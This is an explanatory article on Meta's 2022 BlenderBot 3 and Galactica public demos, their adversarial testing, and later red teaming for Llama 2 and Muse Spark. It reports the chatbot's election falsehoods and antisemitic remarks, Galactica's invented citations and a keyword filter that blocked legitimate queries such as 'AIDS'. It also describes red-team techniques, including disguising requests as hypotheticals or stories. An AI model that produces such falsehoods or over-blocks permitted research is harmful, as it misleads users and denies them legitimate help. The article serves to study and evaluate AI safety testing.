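# BlenderBot 3 and Galactica: Meta's 2022 public demos and the dispute over adversarial testing

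## What BlenderBot 3 and Galactica were and how Meta released them

BlenderBot 3 and Galactica were AI systems that Meta, the company that owns Facebook, released to the public in 2022. BlenderBot 3, launched on 5 August, was a chatbot that could converse on almost any subject. Galactica, launched on 15 November, wrote scientific text such as encyclopedia entries, literature reviews and answers with references. By 8 August, BlenderBot 3 was making antisemitic remarks and casting doubt on whether Joe Biden was president, as Hearing reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* (2022). Scientists soon showed that Galactica wrote convincing falsehoods, and Meta took the demo offline on its third day. Many observers concluded that Meta had not tested the systems against hostile or careless use. At the time of both launches, few people outside the field had used a system of this kind,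 because OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022.

Each system was built around a language model, a program trained on text to predict what comes next, which lets it write one word after another. Developers measure a model's size in parameters, the adjustable numbers set by training, and its training text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A base model is a language model without further training to follow instructions or avoid harmful answers. It continues a text in a likely way, but what it writes can be false. Researchers call fluent output that is false or invented, such as a reference to a paper that does not exist, a hallucination. Meta offered both systems as public demos, websites where people with access can try a research system that is not a product.

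The dispute over the two demos is about adversarial testing, which means testing a system with inputs chosen to make it fail. Some adversarial tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule, so researchers can run the same items on different models. Meta's researchers did this with BlenderBot 3's predecessor. ParlAI's *BlenderBot 2.0*, a project page on Meta's platform for dialogue research, reports that they gave several models the same four groups of test messages and counted the replies that at least one automated tool flagged. In the adversarial group, the share of flagged replies fell from 23.33% for the first BlenderBot to 5% for a version of BlenderBot 2 of the same size.

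Red teaming is adversarial testing in which people or programs search for new failures, usually before release. A red teamer who sees a bot deflect a crude insult will try a polite version, then a joke, then a question about history. A benchmark with a fixed list of prompts cannot adapt like this, so a model can do well on it and still fail with its first inventive user. A company accused of skipping adversarial testing may therefore have done a lot of benchmarking but no red teaming.

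### BlenderBot 3

Meta built BlenderBot 3 on OPT-175B, its own base model with 175 billion parameters, which made the chatbot about 58 times the size of BlenderBot 2. Researchers then trained it further on conversations, so it was no longer a base model when the public first used it. The training data included a new set of more than 20,000 conversations on over 1,000 topics, according to Meta's announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (2022).

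BlenderBot 3 used the same language model for a series of steps to produce each reply, according to the project's technical report, *BlenderBot 3* (2022). Suppose a user asks how her football club did last night. The model first determines whether the message calls for an internet search. If it does, the model writes a query, and a search engine returns pages. The model then copies a relevant sentence from them, which the researchers call knowledge. The system also keeps short notes from earlier in the conversation, for instance that this user has supported the club since childhood, and the model can select a relevant one. Finally, it writes the reply using the conversation so far, the knowledge sentence and the note.

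Search gave the chatbot access to facts newer than its training text, and a sentence copied from a real page is a better basis for an answer than the model's parameters alone. But the page could be wrong or bigoted, and the model still wrote the final reply freely, so it could contradict the copied sentence. Meta AI's launch post, *BlenderBot 3* (2022), described how users could see the search results or memories behind each message, along with a notice when the system had detected and avoided an inappropriate response.

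Meta put a safety layer around the whole sequence. Its main part was a safety classifier, a separate model that labels messages safe or unsafe, and a list of keywords served as a backup. The system applied both checks to the user's message and then to the chatbot's planned reply. If either check flagged either message, the chatbot changed the subject instead of replying normally.

This safeguard was useful, but it screened only for offence, so it would not catch a polite reply that named the wrong president. A keyword list also misses prejudice expressed in ordinary words, which leaves the classifier to catch it. Stricter checks could make the bot tiresome to talk to, because it would change the subject too often. Meta AI acknowledged that avoiding sensitive topics could make replies seem off-topic, and accepted some loss of engagement for safety. It had also trained the chatbot to respond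 to complaints about bad replies in ways more likely to keep the conversation civil.

Meta limited the demo to adults in the United States. Users had to acknowledge that it was for research and entertainment only and that it could make untrue or offensive statements. They also had to agree not to provoke offensive statements on purpose. This last condition seems inconsistent with the launch post, which called the live demo Meta's "most stringent safety test", because users who complied could not red-team the chatbot. Meta evidently did not expect everyone to comply, since the same post described methods for handling users trying to trick the model.

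Besides the website, Meta published the code, the training datasets and smaller versions of the model. It offered the full version on request to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories.

Meta released the BlenderBot 3 demo to collect conversations for later training. Earlier research had relied mostly on paid annotators in controlled settings, and Meta's researchers argued that such people do not talk to a chatbot the way the public does. Users of the demo could give any message a thumbs up or thumbs down, and could explain a thumbs down with a reason such as "off-topic" or "rude". The researchers planned to filter out or discount feedback that looked suspicious, partly by looking at a user's behaviour across several conversations. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes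 a successor, BlenderBot 3x, trained on data from the demo. The researchers also released more than 353,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share them, after removing identifying details.

*BlenderBot 3* states in a first-page footnote that the model was not updated online. It therefore did not learn while people were chatting, and one user's abuse could not alter the model that the next user used. Abuse could influence only the rest of the same conversation, through the dialogue history and the stored notes.

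Fortune (2022) compared BlenderBot 3 to Tay, the Microsoft bot that produced Holocaust denial and misogyny in 2016 and that people remember as a program its users corrupted. Meta's wording did little to prevent the impression that users could change BlenderBot 3 in the same way. The technical report's subtitle describes an agent that "continually learns", and Meta promised in its launch post that the model would become better and safer as more people interacted with it. Both descriptions refer to a cycle in which Meta collects conversations, retrains the model and releases a new version. In the first days, reporters saw the model as Meta had released it, so blaming users doesn't answer the question of what Meta had tested beforehand.

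### Galactica

Galactica came from a different and much smaller group at Meta AI, the Papers with Code team, named after its website, which links machine-learning papers to their code. Ross Taylor, the lead author, later said the team had eight people, about a tenth as many as other such projects had at the time (quoted in Willison 2023).

*Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) starts from the premise that scientists can no longer keep up with the literature. The team noted that one preprint server alone received an average of 516 papers a day in May 2022. They argued that search engines find documents but leave people to organise and combine them, and that a language model trained on the literature might do some of that work.

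Meta trained five versions of Galactica, the largest with 120 billion parameters. The training text contained 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million scientific papers. Most of the rest was computer code, reference works, and databases of proteins, chemical compounds, and the like. Only about 1% came from a filtered crawl of the general web, because the team wanted to keep out the misinformation and stereotypes in uncurated text. The collection was small for such a large model, and the team trained on it about four and a quarter times, for a total of 450 billion tokens.

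Two additions to the training text shaped what Galactica could do. The first was a pair of special tokens around every citation, enclosing the cited paper's title and an author's name. After training on millions of these papers, the model could take a sentence followed by an opening citation token and write the reference it predicted would come next.

Galactica generated the title of that reference from its parameters, as it did the rest of its prose, rather than looking it up. In a test on 1,869 citations from real papers, the largest version named the cited work 36.6% of the time, compared with 8.2% for the best search method the team tested. But unlike a search method, which returns a real paper even when it picks the wrong one, Galactica could invent a title. Taylor and colleagues knew of this danger. They had also tried identifying papers by code instead of by title, and found that titles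 gave more accurate predictions but were more prone to hallucination in the smaller versions.

The second addition was a reasoning token, which marked off step-by-step working before an answer. In one example in the paper, the problem is to find the extra force needed to lift a needle off the surface of water. The working consists of a rearranged equation for surface tension, a short program to do the multiplication, and the program's result, which gives an answer of 0.0051 newtons. An ordinary computer could run such a program for the model, although the team did not need this in its own experiments.

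Unusually for the time, the researchers also mixed task prompts into the main training text, pairing questions with answers, passages with summaries, and molecules with their properties. These prompts made up only about 0.3% of the tokens and were meant to let the model handle common tasks as soon as someone downloaded it. Other laboratories did this training in a separate round afterwards, known as instruction tuning, which Taylor and colleagues left as likely useful follow-up work. Galactica therefore remained a base model, though it had some practice at answering questions. A base model given the opening lines of an encyclopedia article about something that does not exist will most likely continue the article.

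The Galactica paper envisioned more than a research tool for specialists. Its introduction presents language models as "the next interface for how humans access scientific knowledge", and the team used Galactica to help write the abstract and the conclusion. The paper's list of future work says that users need assurance that generated text is correct, and that developing a layer of verification is critical before anyone builds production applications on language models. The paper also argues strongly for adding retrieval, which lets a model consult documents. BlenderBot 3 already had retrieval, but Galactica did not. The introduction and the list of future work are consistent if the first describes a long-term vision and the second describes the state of the technology in 2022, but visitors to the demo could judge only the 2022 model.

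Meta's publicity emphasized Galactica's potential uses, which The Decoder reported included literature reviews, wiki articles, lecture notes and answers with citations. According to TechTalks' *Three key takeaways from Meta’s Galactica AI* (2022), posts on Twitter gave the impression that the model could write its own scientific papers. On the site, Meta also warned visitors that language models' outputs are not guaranteed to be truthful, even after training on high-quality data, that Galactica did best on well-cited concepts, and that its text might look authentic but be inaccurate. Fine print with every output repeated the warning, as quoted in AI Business' *Meta’s Galactica AI Criticized as ‘Dangerous’ for Science*: "Outputs may be unreliable! Language Models are prone to hallucinate text."

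Meta's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, the model card or fact sheet released with the model, named researchers who study language models in science as the main intended users and cautioned against production use without safeguards. The model was released under a non-commercial licence. The demo reached a far wider public than these researchers, and Taylor later described it as a base model released "without checks". Like the BlenderBot group, his team hoped to learn from visitors, in this case by finding out what scientists would ask a language model and using those questions in later training. When Papers with Code paused the demo, it thanked people for their feedback and kept the models available to researchers, according to a notice preserved in the chat archive of the Lean community (2022), a group of mathematicians and programmers who had been trying Galactica.

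## What the public demos produced

### BlenderBot 3's replies

Jeff Horwitz, a Wall Street Journal reporter, tried BlenderBot 3 on the weekend of its launch and posted screenshots on Twitter. Bloomberg's *Meta’s AI Chatbot Repeats Election and Anti-Semitic Conspiracies* (2022) reported that in one conversation the chatbot wrote that Donald Trump was still president and "always will be". Joe Biden had been in office for a year and a half. CNN got the same error in its own conversations. *It didn’t take long for Meta’s new chatbot to say something offensive* (Thorbecke, 2022) quoted a reply that there was "definitely a lot of evidence" of a stolen election.

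The chatbot made the error more than once, but not every time. When Bloomberg's reporters tried it, its replies were approving of President Biden in one conversation and supportive of Bernie Sanders in another.

Horwitz also posted an antisemitic exchange. In the conversation Daily Dot reproduced, the chatbot was discussing the role of Jews in the American labor movement and in women's rights when it added that they were "overrepresented among america's super rich". Horwitz asked whether it believed people who say that Jews control the economy, and it replied that this was "not implausible", since many wealthy families had historically been Jewish. His question was leading, but the chatbot had already brought up Jewish wealth. The Media Leader's *Meta’s new AI chatbot spouts offensive speech* (2022) reproduced a post of 7 August in which Horwitz wrote that an exchange came from "a fresh browser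 and a brand new conversation". If so, notes from an earlier chat could not have influenced it.

Many of the other replies were merely odd. The chatbot told an Insider reporter that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was "too creepy and manipulative". *'It is painful to see some of these offensive responses'* (Meyer, 2022) includes replies to other users that called him "a good businessman" and "a bad person". The Conversation reported that even a neutral question, "Any thoughts on Mark Zuckerberg?", drew the reply that his company exploits people for money. The chatbot also described itself as a Christian, a plumber, and a human being with an Asian wife. Its claims to be human resulted partly from its design because, as Xu and colleagues later explained, Meta's researchers intended the model to play a human character.

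BlenderBot 3 could introduce a false answer at several steps in composing a reply. It might rely on its training text instead of searching. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, suggested to CNN that Trump was president in most of the older data, which would make his name the likely answer. If the chatbot did search, it might find an old page or an article about election denial. It then copied a sentence without its context. An article that debunks a claim usually has to state it, so the copied sentence could be the claim the article refutes. The model could also copy a correct sentence and then contradict it.

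Searching also made the chatbot inconsistent. Two people who worded a question differently could trigger different searches and get answers based on different pages, one admiring Zuckerberg and one attacking him. No one can tell from a reply alone how the chatbot arrived at it.

Later that month, a colleague of Marietje Schaake asked the chatbot "Who is a terrorist?" and it replied with Schaake's name. Nothing in the question steered it towards her. Schaake had served for a decade in the European Parliament and worked on technology policy at Stanford University, according to The New York Times' *What Can You Do When A.I. Lies About You?* (2023). The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems, preserves her post about the exchange and gives the date as 25 August. It lists the antisemitic remarks as a separate incident, dated 7 August.

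### How often BlenderBot 3 failed

On 8 August Joelle Pineau, who ran fundamental AI research at Meta, responded with figures, which Meta added to the top of its launch post, *BlenderBot 3*. The demo had already collected 70,000 conversations. Users had flagged 0.11% of the chatbot's responses as inappropriate, 1.36% as nonsensical and 1% as off-topic. These percentages came from feedback by a quarter of the participants on 260,000 of the chatbot's messages, so 0.11% is about 286 messages. Some reports, including Government Technology's *How long did it take for Meta's new chatbot to start spewing*, mistakenly described the 260,000 messages as conversations, which would imply far more bad replies.

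The very low rate of offensive replies in Pineau's figures may be an underestimate, because it counts only replies that users noticed and reported. Xu and colleagues analysed 227,637 conversations that users had agreed to share between the launch and 17 November 2022. Only about 4.5% of the chatbot's messages in them had received any reaction, favourable or unfavourable.

For a better estimate, the researchers paid online crowdworkers to judge a sample of messages. Three people judged each message, and the majority decided. The table compares their judgments with the users' flags.

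| Fault in the chatbot's message | Users' flags, to 8 August | Users' flags, to 17 November | Crowdworkers' judgment, to 17 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate | 0.11% | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| Nonsensical | 1.36% | 1.04% | 6.0% |
| Off-topic | 1% | 0.85% | 2.1% |

By the crowdworkers' standard, the chatbot was inappropriate about eleven times as often as the flags suggested. At that rate, about 30,000 of the 2.76 million messages it sent in these conversations would be inappropriate, or one for every seven or eight conversations. But the crowdworkers also rated as good 45.8% of the messages that users had flagged as inappropriate. People disagree about what is offensive, and some users may have flagged replies out of mischief.

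The crowdworkers judged 33.6% of the users' messages bad, compared with 16.9% of the chatbot's. They found that 10.3% of the users' messages were inappropriate and another 10.7% ignored what the chatbot had just written.

Hostility from users clearly made the chatbot's behaviour worse, but it did not account for all of the inappropriate messages. Xu and colleagues used the demo's own safety classifier to divide the conversations into two groups. They labelled a conversation adversarial if the classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages, and standard otherwise. The chatbot's messages were inappropriate 2.4% of the time in adversarial conversations and 0.59% of the time in standard ones. Standard conversations were so much more common that, at these rates, they contained nearly four in ten of the inappropriate messages.

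The researchers called this division "relatively arbitrary", and it can misclassify conversations in either direction. A single flag made a conversation of fewer than twenty messages count as adversarial, whatever the user's intentions. But a reporter's politely worded leading question might raise no flag, and the conversation would count as standard.

Publicity also affected the results. Before the launch, Meta recruited a small number of users through advertisements. Their conversations triggered the safety classifier less often than later ones and dealt much less with divisive politics or Meta. After the launch, many conversations were about political disputes, Facebook and Zuckerberg. Xu and colleagues attributed part of the difference to news coverage and social media. People who had seen the screenshots presumably came to the site to produce similar ones.

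The public also exposed a weakness in the safety classifier. Xu and colleagues measured it with an F1 score, which is high only if a classifier catches most unsafe messages and most of the messages it flags are unsafe. BlenderBot 3's classifier scored between 80 and 94 out of 100 on four existing test sets, but 51 on messages from the demo. The comparison puts the classifier at a disadvantage because it had already screened the demo's messages, so any unsafe reply that reached a user was one it had missed. Still, when the researchers retrained it on labelled messages from the demo, its score on such messages rose to 98, while its scores barely changed on three of the four older test sets and fell on the other.

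### BlenderBot 3x

Meta's researchers then used the conversations to improve the chatbot. Much of what people had typed was abuse or nonsense, and training on all of it made the replies worse in a trial. The researchers therefore trained a separate model on ratings from users and crowdworkers to predict whether people would judge a message good or bad. They used its predictions as labels to train the chatbot to make good replies more likely and bad ones less likely. Three rounds of this produced BlenderBot 3x. Crowdworkers rated 94.4% of its replies good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and the share of inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%.

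This comparison used only conversations that had been harmless up to that point, so it is weak evidence about hostile users. The main evidence about them comes from experiments on a much smaller version with 3 billion parameters. In the most hostile conversations, that version gave a safe reply 64.2% of the time without a safety classifier to screen its output. After Xu and colleagues trained it to respond to unsafe conversations with a stock sentence that changed the subject, the figure rose to 99.4%. But the model also began to change the subject in harmless conversations, and the share of its replies that the rating model predicted people would like fell to 39.7%, less than half its previous level.

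The researchers fixed this by varying the stock sentence to mention the conversation's topic, and by training the model not to use it when the conversation was safe. Predicted approval recovered to 90.4%, and 99.6% of replies in the most hostile conversations were rated safe. A classifier, not people, judged both quality and safety, so the safety score may be too high.

Meta left the BlenderBot 3 demo running throughout. The released data include conversations from after 17 November 2022, and the researchers tried BlenderBot 3x on visitors to the same site. The project page for *BlenderBot 3* still describes the demo as live, and neither that page nor the researchers' paper gives a closing date.

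### Galactica's output

Galactica's demo was online for a much shorter time. Meta opened it on 15 November 2022, and within hours users were posting racist and inaccurate articles, according to Gizmodo's *Meta AI Bot Contributed to Fake Research and Nonsense Before Being Pulled*.

The most damaging tests required no tricks, only enough knowledge of the subject to recognise a falsehood. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tried Galactica and wrote on Twitter that "in all cases, it was wrong or biased but sounded right and authoritative", Vice reported. Some of the articles it generated cited nonexistent papers under the names of real researchers, or pointed to code that was not there. Black warned of "an era of deep scientific fakes". Academics writing in The Conversation asked Galactica to explain technical concepts from their own fields. It used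 the right buzzwords but got the details wrong, for instance by mixing up related algorithms.

Other users set out to make Galactica look foolish or dangerous. Gizmodo described a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass and false information about Stanford researchers building software to find gay people on Facebook. Galactica was a base model, so a heading about the benefits of eating crushed glass was likely to produce a list of them. Ross Taylor told Lambert in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents* that "a lot of people were being malicious" with prompts of this kind. He had enjoyed some of the sillier ones, such as a theorem on finding a girlfriend.

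Galactica generated the racist text in response to a request about linguistic prejudice, a subject that scholars study. The text claimed that Black people "don't have a language of their own" and that immigrants speak no language other than that of the country they move to.

Galactica also failed by blocking legitimate queries. Vice reported that Willie Agnew, a computer science researcher, got no results for "queer theory", "racism" and "AIDS". Taylor confirmed to Lambert that his team had installed a filter for certain words, and acknowledged that it had blocked words that are inoffensive in some contexts. A filter of this kind cannot distinguish a slur from a research topic. It blocked searches for AIDS research but allowed the request about linguistic prejudice, which presumably contained no listed word, and Galactica responded with bigoted text. The filter also could not catch false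 statements or invented papers.

#### The false citations

Taylor told Lambert that the invented references came mostly from how his team had set up the demo. They had raised the "temperature" to 0.7, which improved the prose but made the citations worse.

Temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each word. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token. At a temperature of zero, the system always takes the most probable token. At one, it draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. At a temperature *T* between zero and one, it raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. At 0.7, for example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become roughly 69%, 26% and 5%, so the system still picks a token other than the most probable one almost a third of the time.

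Random sampling is useful in prose, where a sentence can continue in many good ways and always choosing the most probable word tends to produce dull, repetitive text. But a title has only one correct wording. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 90% and a single wrong one 10% at each of ten points in a title, it gets the whole title right at temperature zero. At 0.7, it chooses correctly about 96% of the time at each point, but gets all ten right only about 65% of the time. After one wrong word, the model completes the title to fit that word, producing a plausible title for a paper that nobody wrote.

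Taylor's explanation is credible but incomplete. The team could have lowered the temperature for references alone, since a special token marked where each one began. But in the team's own test, the largest version had failed to name the cited paper almost two times in three, so a lower temperature would not have made the citations reliable. Taylor said that when the model could not identify the right paper, it sometimes cited an existing general review article. Temperature also does little to account for the incorrect explanations of algorithms or the article on crushed glass.

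Accurate citations mattered to the team's plans. Taylor said the team had an agreement with Overleaf, a website where scientists write papers, to build Galactica into the site as an assistant that would supply references on request.

#### Two days or three

Vice reported that Meta took the demo down early on Thursday 17 November, after two days of mounting criticism. Gizmodo wrote that Meta paused it two days after it went live, while The Conversation and MIT Technology Review said it lasted three days, the latter in a headline listed in the AI Incident Database's entry for Galactica. Both counts are correct, because the demo was online on three calendar dates, Tuesday to Thursday, but for only about two days in total.

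### Screenshots and user flags as evidence

Almost everything known about Galactica's public failures comes from examples that people chose to post. A genuine screenshot shows that a system can produce a given text, but not how often it does, because people post alarming articles rather than dull, accurate ones and rarely mention how many attempts they made. Black's report that every result he got was wrong or biased is stronger evidence than a single screenshot, but it covers only the questions that one expert chose.

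The BlenderBot 3 demo produced proper counts of flagged replies, though only from people who agreed to share their conversations. These counts measure offensiveness much better than accuracy. Meta's launch post put "incorrect or nonsensical" replies in a single category, so the same figure could include both fluent false claims about the presidency and gibberish. Users could also flag only the falsehoods they recognised. Someone who already believed that Trump had won the 2020 election would have seen nothing wrong with the chatbot's answer, and might well have given it a thumbs up.

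## What Meta tested before release and what its later red teaming added

Meta's researchers tested both systems before release and published the results at launch. Some of the tests were adversarial, but neither technical paper describes red teaming of the system that the public would use.

### The attacks behind BlenderBot 3's safety classifier

Meta trained BlenderBot 3's safety classifier on three datasets, according to *BlenderBot 3*. One contained comments from Wikipedia discussion pages that people had labelled for toxicity. The other two came from crowdworkers whom Meta's researchers had paid to attack earlier systems.

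In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) described how they collected the older of these two sets. They started with a classifier trained on the Wikipedia comments and asked crowdworkers to write offensive messages that it would label safe. They added the successful messages to the training data, retrained the classifier and asked the workers to fool the new version, for three rounds in all. Swearing rarely got past the classifier, so the workers relied more on figures of speech and on insults that take some knowledge of the world to understand.

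The newer set, Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, contains more than 5,000 whole conversations. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Jing Xu, Da Ju and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with several chatbots and try to draw out offensive replies. Other workers then labelled the messages safe or unsafe. Whole conversations can teach a classifier to consider context. For example, "I completely agree" is harmless after a remark about gardening, but not after a slur.

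Both projects were early examples of red teaming, though neither was called that. But the crowdworkers attacked a classifier and chatbots from 2019 and 2020, which were far smaller than BlenderBot 3 and did not search the internet. They were also looking for offensive messages, not false ones. Meta added separate checks that triggered prewritten answers on self-harm and medical subjects such as covid.

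### BlenderBot 3's test results

Before launch, Meta's researchers ran BlenderBot 3 without its filters through Safety Bench, a fixed set of tests for chatbots. One of these tests, which they had also used on BlenderBot 2, has four groups of messages. They checked the replies to these messages with a safety classifier, a list of offensive words and Perspective API, an online service that scores text for toxicity. The table shows the share of replies that at least one tool flagged. The "real-world noise" group is meant to resemble what ordinary users type.

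| Model | Safe messages | Real-world noise | Unsafe, not adversarial | Unsafe and adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First BlenderBot | 2.8% | 15.6% | 26.1% | 16.1% |
| OPT-175B, no examples in prompt | 5.0% | 12.8% | 38.9% | 22.2% |
| OPT-175B, examples in prompt | 6.7% | 13.9% | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| BlenderBot 3, 3 billion parameters | 5.0% | 13.3% | 29.4% | 21.7% |
| BlenderBot 3, 175 billion parameters | 1.1% | 4.4% | 21.7% | 27.8% |

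The full-sized BlenderBot 3 was the safest model in three of the groups and the second worst in the fourth, which was the closest to a deliberate attack. All the percentages are consistent with groups of 180 messages. If each group had 180 messages, the full-sized BlenderBot 3 gave 50 flagged replies in the fourth group and the first BlenderBot gave 29. That difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between the two sizes of BlenderBot 3 could be.

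In another test, the researchers gave the models hateful statements to see whether they would agree. The classifier flagged 42.6% of the full-sized BlenderBot 3's replies, compared with 6.5% of the first BlenderBot's. The other measures were less clear. BlenderBot 3 more often replied without any negative word, which suggests agreement, but a sentiment tool rated fewer of its replies as positive (55.5% against 62.9%).

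The researchers did not explain why a model that was safer with ordinary users did worse under attack. One plausible reason is that a larger model is better at following where a conversation is going, which helps with friendly users but also means it follows a user who is leading it towards bigotry.

These figures are rough, because no person judged the replies. In the adversarial group, all three tools agreed on only 2.8% of BlenderBot 3's replies. Scores also depend on the set-up. ParlAI's page for BlenderBot 2 listed the first BlenderBot's score on adversarial messages as 23.33%, not 16.1%.

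The 27.8% figure is for the model without the demo's filters, so it doesn't estimate how often the demo would fail under attack. The classifier alone accounted for most of the flags, and the demo used a similar classifier as a filter, which would presumably have blocked many of these replies. The researchers published no Safety Bench score with the filters on. Such a score would have been hard to interpret anyway, because an offensive reply that gets past one classifier is likely to get past another trained on similar data.

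Members of the public tested the filtered chatbot in a small trial that Meta ran before launch. They flagged 0.16% of the full-sized model's 9,197 messages, about 15, as rude or inappropriate. The researchers suggested that real conversations might be the best test of safety, because a language model's harms are often unexpected. But most people in such a trial are not looking for those harms.

Two tests measured BlenderBot 3's accuracy, but neither was designed to provoke false claims. In the first, crowdworkers held 100 short conversations with BlenderBot 3 and 100 with the original BlenderBot. They marked 2.1% of BlenderBot 3's messages as factually incorrect, compared with 5.1% of the original's. In the second, the researchers asked BlenderBot 3 and InstructGPT, an OpenAI model, for the latest news about 300 subjects from Wikipedia's record of current events. BlenderBot 3's answers were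 more up to date, but the two models were about equally truthful.

*BlenderBot 3* acknowledged these limits, stating that fixed, crowdsourced test sets "cannot guarantee safety in all situations" and that the model still produced toxic content, especially under attack. The researchers also printed two of their own conversations in which the chatbot got past the safety filter, one about virtual reality and one about kidney transplants, so at least one of them had talked to the chatbot and found failures. The report doesn't describe a systematic effort, with the number of people involved, a list of targets and a count of what they found.

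Meta had thought more about hostile users as a source of bad training data. In a companion study, Ju and colleagues simulated users who deliberately gave false feedback about which messages were safe. When half the users did this, a model trained in the ordinary way made errors 31% of the time, compared with 4% when none did. The best method judged each user's whole record as well as each message and cut the error rate to 12%, but it could protect only future versions of the chatbot.

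### Galactica's benchmarks

Taylor and colleagues tested Galactica for stereotypes, toxicity and truthfulness, and it generally did better than the other models they compared. One test, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,508 pairs of similar sentences and measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence in each pair. An unbiased model would score 50%. Galactica scored 60.5%, against 67.2% for a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and 69.5% for OPT-175B, though it did worse than both on the pairs about age.

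Meta measured Galactica's toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings, some of them already toxic. Galactica wrote 25 continuations for each of 5,000 openings, and Perspective API scored them. They were much less toxic than those of the other models, even after toxic openings. But each continuation was only 20 tokens long, barely a sentence. Perspective API also looks for abusive language, so it could give a low toxicity score to a politely worded article that recommends crushed glass as food.

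The result on truthfulness was a clearer warning. TruthfulQA has 817 questions on subjects such as health and law, written to tempt people and models into repeating common misconceptions. On the multiple-choice version the researchers used, random guessing would score roughly 23%. The largest Galactica model chose the true answer 26% of the time, compared with 21% for OPT-175B. Taylor and colleagues acknowledged that this was still low. Because they had carefully selected their training data, they concluded that poor data could not be the only reason language models struggle with the test.

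Meta did some adversarial testing before releasing Galactica, since TruthfulQA is an adversarial benchmark. But Galactica only answered multiple-choice questions on it, which did not test its writing, and the demo's main attraction was that it wrote articles. The paper reports no red teaming by people and no test of whether long generated articles were true. In the closest test, Galactica described a protein's function from its sequence, and the researchers scored how much the wording overlapped with a database entry. Overlap is not the same as accuracy, because a description that leaves out a single "not" can score almost perfectly.

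A test closer to real use would have taken little effort. A few specialists could each have asked for articles on ten subjects they knew well and marked the errors. Scientists did roughly this within hours of the launch.

### Red teaming in 2022

Methods for red teaming language models were public before both launches. In February 2022, Perez, Huang and colleagues, mostly at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, published *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They used one language model to write 500,000 questions for a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and a classifier trained on Meta's own Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data to identify offensive replies. About 18,000 questions, or 3.7%, drew offensive replies.

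The researchers then trained the questioning model by rewarding it for questions that produced offensive replies. Its success rate rose above 40%, but its questions became repetitive, and most of them involved being invisible. Automated red teaming can therefore find many failures of one kind and miss others.

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (August 2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic instead had 324 crowdworkers make 38,961 attempts to get models to behave badly, on any subject they chose. Models that the researchers had trained on human preferences became harder to attack as they grew larger. Plain language models showed no such trend, which is consistent with BlenderBot 3's poor result on adversarial messages despite its size.

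This second paper appeared after BlenderBot 3's launch but almost three months before Galactica's. It called for shared norms and technical standards for red teaming, which did not yet exist. Meta therefore did not break an established rule in 2022, but it did not use methods that other laboratories had published and that its own researchers had helped develop.

A live trial is no substitute for adversarial testing because it can miss rare errors. Suppose a chatbot makes a serious error once in every 10,000 messages, independently each time. The chance of seeing it at least once in 9,197 messages, the size of BlenderBot 3's trial, is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^9,197, or about 60%. In 260,000 messages, the number used for Meta's figures three days after launch, the error would occur 26 times on average.

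Someone also has to report the error. The comparison with crowdworkers' judgments roughly suggests that users flag only one bad message in eleven. At that rate, the chance that Meta would have learned of this error from the trial falls to about 8%.

Red teamers improve these odds by testing topics where errors are likely, though they have to think of those topics first. If the same error occurs once in every 100 messages about disputed elections, a team that sends 500 such messages has a 99% chance of finding it.

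### Llama 2

Meta described a much larger effort in July 2023, when it released Llama 2, a family of language models that included versions trained for conversation. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 350 people took part in the red teaming, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, misinformation, law and civil rights, and people from varied social and ethnic backgrounds.

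The red teamers tried to get help with crimes such as human trafficking. They also sought sexual content, unqualified medical or financial advice, and private information. They disguised requests as hypothetical questions, misspelled them or built up to them over a long conversation. Asking for a song or a story reliably got harmful material from early versions. Some later versions responded with a warning that the request was inappropriate and then fulfilled it anyway. The researchers used such findings in further training and then ran more rounds of red teaming.

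In its later red teaming, Meta measured progress by the average number of prompts each person found per hour that made the model break the rules. For the smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, so the average time a person needed to find a violation rose from about half an hour to more than two hours. Each new candidate model also resisted an average of 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier rounds.

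This measure captures effort, which a benchmark score does not. But the number can fall either because the model improves or because the red teamers get tired or run out of ideas. It also reflects only the rules the team was trying to break, so a false answer to an innocent question about history would not necessarily count.

### Muse Spark

By 2026, Meta was combining human red teamers with automated attackers and testing the finished product as well as the model. Its most detailed account of this work covers Muse Spark, the model behind its Meta AI assistant. Meta announced the model on 8 April 2026 in *Introducing Muse Spark*, and the model's safety report is dated 28 April. Meta had promised that such reports would include "where our evaluations fell short". It has since introduced newer models (Pogorelec, 2026, *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf*).

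Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* says that an outside company, HandshakeAI, spent about 149 hours attacking several versions of the assistant before release. Its red teamers concentrated on sexual, violent and non-violent crimes and on self-harm. Nine of their 58 attempts against the assistant's "Thinking" mode succeeded. Each attempt was a series of reworded prompts and took 1.62 hours on average. After Meta changed the system, the red teamers retried 34 lines of attack that had worked on earlier versions, adapting them as they went, and two still worked.

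Attackers succeeded about once in every ten hours of attack on the Thinking mode, compared with about once every two hours in the last round on Llama 2's smallest model. Comparing the two figures is not a fair measure of progress because the people, rules and targets differed.

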